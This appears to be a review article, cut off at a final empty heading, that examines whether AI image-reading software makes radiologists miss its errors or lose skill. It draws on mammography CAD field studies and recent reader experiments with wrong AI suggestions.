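# Does hospital AI deskill radiologists, and how often do clinicians miss AI errors when they only check its reads?

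## How radiologists read images with AI, and what losing skill would mean

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Some hospitals have used software to help read these images since the 1990s, and the number of products has grown quickly since about 2016. Current software can mark a suspicious spot, move an urgent scan up the queue or draft the report. As its use has grown, so has the worry that doctors who only check its readings will miss its mistakes, and that doctors who work with it for years will become worse at reading without it. People often treat these as one problem, but each needs its own kind of study.

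### What a radiologist does with one scan

Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, divide reading an image into four steps. The radiologist notices something that may matter (detection), decides that it is abnormal (recognition), works out what type of abnormality it is (discrimination) and arrives at a diagnosis. On a chest X-ray, this might mean noticing a pale spot, deciding that it is not just the shadow of a rib, judging it more like a tumor than an old scar, and naming the likely disease. The later steps depend on detection, because radiologists cannot apply their medical knowledge to a spot they have not noticed.

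The radiologist then writes a report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for a final report by the interpreting physician after every examination. The report's main parts are the findings, which describe what the image shows, and the impression, which gives a diagnosis or a short list of possible ones and suggests any further tests. The physician should proofread the report before signing it. In urgent cases a shorter preliminary report may go out first, and the radiologist must tell the treating doctor about any important differences in the final version.

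Radiologists make mistakes at a steady rate. Waite and colleagues report an error rate of about 4 percent in ordinary practice and about 33 percent on images that contain an abnormality. The first rate is lower because ordinary practice includes many normal scans, which have no abnormality to miss.

Eye-tracking research shows how radiologists miss abnormalities. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round growths. In about 30 percent of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25 percent, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognize it. In the remaining 45 percent, the radiologist looked for longer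 but still made the wrong decision. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives a different split for everyday practice, attributing 60 to 80 percent of errors to not seeing the abnormality and 20 to 40 percent to misjudging it. Much of the difference probably comes from how errors are classified. Waite and colleagues explain that because eye movements aren't tracked in everyday practice, researchers usually count every overlooked abnormality as a perceptual error, even if the radiologist looked at it and dismissed it. The distinction has some practical importance for AI because a mark on the image can correct a failed search, but a radiologist who has already looked at the spot needs a reason to change her mind.

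The skill comes from practice. Experts look at an abnormality sooner than novices do, after fewer stops elsewhere in the image. Novices spend time on conspicuous but irrelevant structures, such as the heart when they are looking for lung nodules. The skill is also narrow, since radiologists did no better than laypeople when Nodine and colleagues had both groups search the crowded pictures in the *Where's Waldo* children's books. A skill acquired through long exposure to one kind of image could plausibly fade, or fail to form, if that exposure changed. Worrying about deskilling is therefore reasonable, but these findings don't show that it has happened.

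### How researchers score a reader

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The table shows roughly what happened to every 1,000 women under the standard method, in whole numbers.

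| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags. Here it was 5 of 7, or 73.8 percent on the trial's unrounded figures. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader clears, which was 978 of 993, or 98.5 percent. The recall rate, the share of screened people called back for more tests, was 2 percent. The two women in the lower left cell had interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. Some interval cancers grow after the screen or are invisible on it, so not all of them are reading errors.

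Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a reader who cleared all 1,000 women without looking would be right 993 times and miss all seven cancers.

Radiologists also grade how suspicious an image looks. For mammograms they use a standard scale called BI-RADS, and a radiologist who recalls women at a lower grade will catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the curve, scores a reader or a model across all such thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a prostate MRI study with 61 readers, which the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarizes, AI assistance raised the AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At one fixed threshold, sensitivity rose from 94.3 to 96.8 percent and specificity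 from 46.7 to 50.1 percent.

With seven cancers in 1,000 women, a trial in real practice has to be very large, and MASAI enrolled more than 105,000. Most researchers therefore run reader studies, in which clinicians read past cases with known answers. These sets usually contain far more disease than clinicians see in practice. In one chest X-ray experiment in the same review, 60 of the 120 images contained malignant nodules. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of detection software, accepts such enriched sets but warns that they will probably change how readers perform. People who expect disease in half the images search differently from people who expect it in one of 150, so an error rate from a reader study does not carry over directly to a clinic.

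### Where AI enters the work

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, of which 1,230, or 76 percent, were for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* gives a similar share up to the end of 2025, with 1,094 of 1,430. These counts do not show how many hospitals use the devices, how often they use them, or whether patients benefit. All but 61 of the 1,614 devices took the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but, according to Mesko, does not require a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Makers or users had studied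 outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for three devices.

The order of reading matters for both worries. In independent reading, the clinician forms a judgment before seeing the AI's output. In verification reading, the AI produces the reading first, and the clinician accepts, edits or rejects it. In Knowable Magazine, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, imagines a tool that finds 95 percent of lung nodules on chest CT, where radiologists find 90 percent. The tool would miss 50 of 1,000 nodules. If the radiologist's misses were unrelated to the tool's, an independent reading would find 45 of those 50. The real gain is smaller because some nodules are hard for both people and software to find, and it disappears if the radiologist looks only where the tool points.

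In the oldest arrangements, the software marks the image, and the FDA's guidance distinguishes two of these arrangements. When the software is a second reader, it shows its marks only after the radiologist has finished a conventional reading, so the marks serve as a check on an independent human reading. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start. The radiologist still searches the image and writes the report, so she does more than verify the marks, but her reading is independent only if she looks at the image before turning them on.

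Breast screening programs have tried using AI as a separate reader. In one design, which Ng and colleagues put into routine practice, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If both cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, a further reader decided. This detected an additional 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls, and kept the two original readings independent. A second design by the same group saves more labor because the AI replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first, and only disagreements go to another person. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, this removed up to 87 percent of second human readings, while the first radiologist still read independently.

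Triage, or sorting by risk, changes the order in which radiologists see scans. In one hospital deployment, AI cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lung. The radiologist still reads the whole scan, but its place near the front of the queue hints that the AI found something, so the reading is not fully independent. A scan that the software wrongly ranks as normal may wait longer. In a simulation of chest X-ray triage, the average delay for critical findings fell, but the longest delays could grow unless the designers added safeguards. Some radiologists have proposed a stronger form of triage, in which senior staff would read the scans that the AI flags and junior staff would only verify the ones it calls normal.

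Checking an AI-drafted report is the plainest form of verification reading, because the radiologist starts from finished sentences about what the image shows. US regulation of these tools is at an early stage. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA has, however, given two drafting products its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The first is a chest X-ray tool from Aidoc (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The second, from Harrison.ai, was announced in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

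In a few settings, no specialist reads the image. The best-known example is outside radiology, in screening for eye damage from diabetes. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 patients in which an autonomous system reached a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent without a specialist checking its results. Specialists can't be misled by the software in this arrangement, but they also get no practice reading the images.

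### Error, lost skill and skill never gained

Wrong AI advice can lead a radiologist into error. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own judgment would have been better. Automation complacency means looking less carefully because a machine is also looking, and it is the greater danger with false-negative advice, where the AI marks nothing although disease is present. The opposite fault is automation neglect, giving the advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would look for over-reliance by checking how often a radiologist accepts the AI's results. If a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, at least four of the accepted results are wrong, and Kottler said someone should talk to that radiologist.

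To measure this kind of error, researchers need the same cases read both with wrong AI advice and with no advice. Comparing cases the AI got wrong with cases it got right would not isolate the effect of the advice, because images that software misreads are often hard for people too, and readers might have missed those cancers anyway. When the same people read the same images twice, the FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks between sessions so that memory of the first does not affect the second. It also recommends randomizing the order of cases and reading conditions.

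Deskilling is a lasting fall in what a clinician can do without AI, after a period of working with it. Measuring it means comparing clinicians' unaided performance before and after they start using AI, preferably alongside similar clinicians who did not get it, since patients, equipment and workload also change over time. A convincing study would also test people more than once, some time after the AI arrived, to tell a lasting fall from a temporary one. In a study that Waite and colleagues cite, for example, experienced radiologists at the end of a night shift moved their eyes over bone X-rays much as rested trainees do, but they were tired and had not lost their skill.

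Evidence that radiologists accept wrong AI suggestions does not show that they have lost skill. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may still read the same kind of image well with the software off. Conversely, a radiologist whose skill has faded may score well for years with an accurate tool, and the loss will show only when the tool fails or is missing. Over-reliance may cause deskilling, because a person who stops searching images also stops practicing the search, but experiments that give radiologists wrong advice do not test this. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, found that some writers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its result.

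Few studies have measured deskilling directly. The 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found one study that measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. In that study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found fewer precancerous growths after they had grown used to having it.

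Trainees may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place because AI has always done the task for them. Natali and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition", and others call it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the latter term to Berzin and Topol, who also named "mis-skilling", which means learning wrong habits from wrong output. For example, if triage software moves a scan to the top of the list with an alert for bleeding in the brain, the trainee loses the chance to read it before seeing the software's answer. *AI In Dental Education* ties never-skilling to the training years, but it can also affect experienced doctors, because someone with twenty years of practice may still have seen very few cases of a particular disease.

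A study of whether AI hinders trainees' learning has to compare two groups, one taught with AI and one without, preferably assigned at random, and then test both on new cases with the software switched off. A before-and-after comparison is not enough because trainees improve with time whether or not they use AI, so a rising score would hide the problem. If the group taught with AI keeps it during the test, the result measures how well the trainees work with the tool, not what they have learned.

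## Computer-aided detection in mammography: the first mass deployment

Worries about missed errors and lost skill are older than today's AI. American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms in the late 1990s, and about ten years later they used it to read most of the country's screening mammograms. CAD predates the deep learning behind current image-reading software, and it raised far more false alarms. Its record is still useful because researchers followed hundreds of thousands of women and used cancer registries to identify cancers the radiologists had missed.

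### Approval, payment and spread

The FDA first approved CAD for mammography in June 1998, when it cleared R2 Technology's ImageChecker. The early evidence came from laboratory studies, in which researchers ran the software on selected mammograms and counted how many of the cancers it marked. These studies did not test what radiologists would do with the marks.

In 2001, after CAD had been approved, radiologists still used it on fewer than 5 percent of US screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly serves people aged 65 and over, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised what it paid. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The move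 from film to digital mammography in the same years probably also contributed, because CAD was easier to use when nobody had to scan films first.

By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year. Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who had led two of the largest studies of CAD, argued in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* that Congress should end Medicare coverage. The separate payment ended in 2017, when new billing codes included CAD in the fee for the mammogram, so a clinic now receives the same amount whether or not it uses the software.

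### How CAD worked, and the order of reading

The software analyzed a digital copy of the mammogram and marked spots that resembled cancer, either masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). It did not recommend whether to recall the woman. Radiologists were supposed to use it as a second reader, displaying the marks only after their own reading and then rechecking any marked spot they had passed over.

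If radiologists kept to this order, CAD could add recalls but could not cause a missed cancer. R2 similarly stated in its labeling that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when radiologists use the device as labeled (quoted in Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*). This holds only if the radiologist searches as carefully as she would without the software and never drops a suspicion because the software left the spot unmarked. If the same readers find fewer cancers of equal difficulty with CAD than without it, some of them are probably not using it this way.

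Most CAD marks were false. An early evaluation, cited in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), found that ImageChecker detected about 90 percent of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each woman's set of images. In another test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one additional cancer in every 1,000 women screened, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

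### Results in ordinary practice

Fenton and colleagues published the first large field study in 2007. It covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, all using ImageChecker, so the researchers could compare results there before and after adoption.

After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their recall rate rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, and specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but this could easily be chance, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, after adjustment for differences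 among patients, radiologists and facilities. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 28.1 to 37.4 percent of the cancers found. CAD was good at marking calcifications, which often accompany these carcinomas. Finding them early may prevent some invasive cancers, but they tend to develop slowly, so the benefit is uncertain.

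Many radiologists rejected the study. Diagnostic Imaging reported that prominent radiologists criticized its design and conclusions, although they shared the concern that some colleagues were misusing CAD. There was room for doubt because the study covered only seven facilities that adopted CAD, an average of 18 months of use, and one early product.

The second study by Fenton's group, in 2011, was much larger, covering more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Healio's *Adding CAD to mammography failed to improve detection rate* (2011) reports that specificity was again lower with CAD, as was the share of recalled women who had cancer. Detection of invasive cancer did not improve. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* notes that radiologists using CAD also did not find invasive tumors at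 a more favorable stage or size, or before they had reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that CAD was not finding the same cancers earlier. In MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*, the researchers warn that CAD as then used might have "little or no impact on breast cancer mortality."

Both studies used film, so CAD might still have done better on digital images with experienced users. Lehman and colleagues tested this on 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the examinations. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. Excluding each radiologist's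 first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it.

Lehman and colleagues then looked only at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, because they worked both at sites that used it and at sites that didn't. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in ability, which the study's main comparison could not do.

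However, the gap is based on few cancers. These radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, the smaller group would contain about 230 cancers, and a gap of six percentage points would be around 15 of them. The adjusted odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97, where 1 would mean no difference). The radiologists may also have used CAD on harder mammograms, or seen different patients at the sites that had it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for their main finding that CAD brought no benefit.

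*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) was a randomized trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. This comparison is useful to screening programs that want to save labor. But the trial had no group with a single reader working without CAD, so it cannot show whether CAD made that reader better or worse.

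### What readers did when CAD missed a cancer

The field studies did not record which cancers the software had marked. Alberdi and colleagues addressed this in a laboratory experiment that grew out of an earlier British trial of ImageChecker. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose many cancers the software had missed. Twenty film readers, a mix of radiologists and other trained staff, judged the cases with CAD. As in the earlier trial, the researchers told them to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks.

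These readers found only 52 percent of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To check whether the cases were very hard, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same mammograms without CAD. That group found 68 percent. The table shows the share of correct decisions on the cancers, grouped by what the software had done.

| Software output | Cancers | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
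|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other spots | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The figures of 21 and 46 percent apply only to the nine cancers on which the software placed no marks. For all 20 cancers that it missed, the averages work out to about 39 percent with CAD and 57 percent without. Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. With those six removed, readers still recognized fewer of the unmarked cancers with CAD (33 percent) than without it (54 percent).

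The main weakness is that different people read in the two conditions. The researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD were generally less inclined to recall patients. They cleared more of the unmarked normal cases (94 percent against 88 percent) and found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though the difference for marked cancers could be due to chance. Part of the gap in cancers found may therefore reflect the groups' different habits. But a general reluctance to recall would not easily explain why that gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

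The experiment also exaggerated the software's failures. CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30 percent in the earlier trial, where all 20 readers in the CAD group had learned what to expect from it. The researchers did not warn them of the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterward, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. The 21 percent figure therefore describes readers whose software missed far more cancers than they had learned to expect, and is not an estimate of how often radiologists missed unmarked cancers in clinics.

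Taplin and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2006 reader study. When CAD left a visible mass unmarked, doctors identified 37.4 percent of the cancers without the software and 30.1 percent with it, as Patient Care reported. When CAD marked the mass, the figures were almost the same, at 82.7 percent without the software and 83.1 percent with it. The loss of 7 percentage points, compared with 25 in Alberdi's experiment, also occurred among the cancers that CAD left unmarked.

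### Readers whom CAD helped and readers whom it harmed

In the earlier British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases once with CAD and once without, and their average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly. Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were canceling out, so they reanalyzed the results for the 60 cancers in the set.

They gave each cancer a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They also scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases without CAD, using the formula

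ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A reader who recalls people at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity scores 0.6. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it. Each model predicts the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two predictions estimates the effect of CAD for each pairing of reader and cancer.

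CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most able readers on the 15 harder cancers. The gain affected more decisions than the loss because it covered far more readings. It represents about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, while the loss represents about 13 fewer out of 89.

The finding about the best readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups of readers after seeing where the effects appeared, which makes a chance pattern easier to mistake for a real one. Readers who score highest in one session also tend to score lower in the next because high scores are partly luck. The researchers doubted that this mattered much, since readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but six readers are too few to rule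 it out. The reanalysis does show that readers can change many decisions even when the average effect is near zero. Establishing that CAD harms the best readers in particular would take a new experiment with the groups defined in advance.

### Why CAD failed to help

The best explanation for the missed cancers is that readers relied on the absence of marks. If so, the losses should be concentrated among cancers the software left unmarked, and both Alberdi and Taplin found this pattern. Alberdi and colleagues also found signs of this reliance in the earlier trial. Readers who were unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move toward the correct decision, no recall, when they had CAD. The absence of marks may have reassured them, which would help healthy women but harm women whose cancers the software had missed.

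Readers may have erred by ending their search early because they saw no marks (automation complacency), or by noticing something suspicious and dismissing it because the software had not marked it (automation bias). Alberdi and colleagues thought both were possible. Telling them apart would require eye tracking or a record of each reader's opinion before the marks appeared.

Radiologists had some reason to trust a mammogram that CAD left unmarked. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the software marks 90 percent of cancers and leaves 18 percent of normal cases unmarked, roughly as in the early tests. About 180 women would have no marks, and about one in 360 of them would have cancer, compared with one in 200 of all the women screened. But the software and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers, so the absence of a mark was least reliable for the cancers on which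 a radiologist most needed help. In the British trial's set, CAD correctly marked 36 of 40 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but only 9 of 20 that they had missed.

Distraction by false marks explains the extra recalls. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that had come to light after a negative screen. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings, compared with 32.2 percent without it, but they also recalled 23.9 percent of the women without cancer, compared with 16.9 percent. All 19 radiologists recalled more people with CAD. Fenton and colleagues also found that recalls rose after CAD arrived. In Lehman's later study of digital mammograms, however, recall rates were no higher with CAD, possibly because radiologists had learned to dismiss most marks.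 False marks may also have tired readers or drawn their attention away from real cancers, but none of these studies tested that directly.

Differences between sites could account for some of the field results. In Fenton's 2007 study, the facilities that never adopted CAD had older patients with denser breasts and more experienced radiologists. These differences cannot easily explain the change within the seven adopting facilities, where patients and staff stayed much the same. Those facilities recalled fewer women than the others before CAD and more afterward. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed there at the same time. Site differences are a more serious concern in Lehman's comparison of 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, because they did so at different facilities.

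### Why these studies do not show deskilling

None of these studies measured a lasting loss of skill. Fenton and colleagues compared radiologists' readings before CAD with their readings while using it. Nobody then switched the software off to test whether the radiologists had become worse than they were before CAD. Alberdi's readers were using CAD when they missed the unmarked cancers, and they were compared with a different group of readers.

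Lehman's 107 radiologists come closest to a test of deskilling, because they read some mammograms with CAD and others without it during the same years. They did better without it, which suggests that any harm came from using CAD during the reading itself. But Lehman and colleagues didn't measure how well these radiologists read before they first used CAD, so their unaided sensitivity of 89.6 percent may have fallen, risen or stayed the same since then. CAD was used on most American mammograms for years, and these studies don't show whether it changed how well radiologists could read without it.

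### What carries over to deep learning

Newer systems are more accurate than CAD and have done better in screening trials. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, tested a newer AI-based system on the mammograms of 204 women with breast cancer. On the mammograms taken at diagnosis, its sensitivity was 84.7 percent and its specificity 91.5 percent. The older software in the 120-case test had left only 18 percent of normal cases unmarked. The two sets of images are not directly comparable, and women who all have cancer are not a screening population, but the difference in false alarms is very large. With so few false marks, radiologists have less to dismiss, so the extra recalls and biopsies of the CAD years are a poor guide to how many newer software will cause.

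The danger of relying on the absence of marks may well carry over to newer software, and greater accuracy could strengthen the habit. If the rates in Park's study held in screening, about one unmarked woman in 1,200 would have cancer, compared with one in 360 under the older rates. A radiologist would have better grounds for trusting an unmarked mammogram, but would see cancers the software had missed so rarely that she would have little chance to learn when not to trust it. Telling her to read the images first may not prevent this reliance, since Alberdi's readers had the same instruction.

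## Mammography experiments in which the AI was wrong

Alberdi's study used older software and compared its readers with a different group of people. Since 2023 several teams have run similar experiments with modern AI or a realistic simulation of it, and most have compared the same radiologists under different conditions. Radiologists at every level of experience did worse on mammograms when the AI was wrong. The size of the harm is less certain, because the best-known experiment never had radiologists read without AI, and several later ones had everyone read without AI first.

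### A sham AI that gave wrong grades

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested grades themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The system appeared to load and evaluate each image, then displayed a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which areas supposedly led to the answer, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

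The table shows how often each group gave the correct grade. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
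| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. Radiologists with five months of practice would not normally match colleagues with nearly eleven years, so the correct suggestions probably raised the inexperienced group's scores. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists graded two or three correctly on average, while the very experienced ones graded five or six correctly.

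Nobody read these mammograms without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 percent therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the beginners would have graded half of the mammograms correctly on their own, each effect would be about 30 percentage points. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. This is less of a concern here because the researchers chose which mammograms got wrong suggestions, while real software tends to make mistakes on difficult images.

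The experiment had no unaided reading, so it is unclear how much of this was automation bias. Some readers might have been just as wrong on their own. The inexperienced readers gave the AI a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves two out of ten for skill. It is sensible for a beginner with so little confidence to follow a system that has just been right ten times in a row, even if it turns out badly. The very experienced readers are harder to excuse, since they could presumably have graded more than 45.5 percent of the mammograms correctly without the AI. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust an AI may stop thinking critically about its results and "start mindlessly following them" (quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*).

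A larger experiment by an overlapping team gives a rough idea of the missing unaided baseline. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, with wrong AI suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, and in 16 percent of the tasks they never did. They were right in 78 percent of decisions when the AI was right, 28 percent when it was wrong and 61 percent when they had not looked at its suggestion. Accuracy was therefore about 17 percentage points higher with correct advice than with none, and about 33 points lower with wrong advice. However, 61 percent is not a fair unaided score, because the radiologists chose when to do without the AI, and most of their correct answers without it were on clearly normal or clearly abnormal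 breasts.

These radiologists also rejected many correct suggestions. They were right in 64 percent of all decisions, while the AI's suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70 percent of the time.

Both experiments scored exact BI-RADS grades, and a wrong grade is not always a missed cancer. A radiologist who gives a 4 (suspicious) to a mammogram that should get a 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) will still recommend a biopsy, but one who gives it a 2 (benign) will send the woman home. So the beginners' 19.8 percent does not mean they missed four-fifths of the cancers. Sánchez also points out that the readings in Dratsch's experiment had no consequences for patients, and that the sham AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. He takes the experiment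 as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but does not treat its figures as an estimate for routine screening.

### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested a real AI product and included an unaided reading, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. The ten participants read mammograms for England's public breast screening program and had done so for a median of 14 years. They first read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

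The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. Of the 60 women in the set, 40 had cancer and 20 were healthy. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers and had marked something in 14 of the healthy women.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The typical reader found 10 of the 14 alone and five or six with the AI. The same readers had found most of these cancers without AI six weeks earlier, so the drop cannot be because the cancers were invisible.

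On the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The typical reader correctly cleared three of these women when reading alone and five or six with the AI. The low display threshold may explain why false marks, oddly, seemed to make readers less likely to recall healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, and only two did with the AI. A reader who already had a suspicion might take a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 as reassurance. If so, some readers cleared these women by following the AI's low scores, which were right in these cases, rather than by overruling a false alarm.

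Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers handled false marks well. That seems generous, since the typical reader still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. However, the false marks did not make readers recall more women than they had on their own.

The cause of both changes is less certain because all ten readers did the unaided round first. In the second round they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had falsely marked, which could also happen if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. They probably weren't relying on memory of the images, since the rounds were six weeks apart and the FDA recommends four. But they now knew what kind of test they were taking, and other things may have changed between the rounds. Having half of the readers start with the AI would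 have controlled for the order of the rounds. Only a large order effect could account for a fall of 32 percentage points, but it is unknown how much of the fall was due to order.

The sample also included only 14 cancers, so each one counted for seven percentage points of a reader's score, and a different set of 14 could have given a noticeably different result. Taib and colleagues called the work a pilot. They acknowledged that they had tested only one company's software and that the readers, though experienced with mammograms, had little experience with AI.

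### What the eye tracking showed

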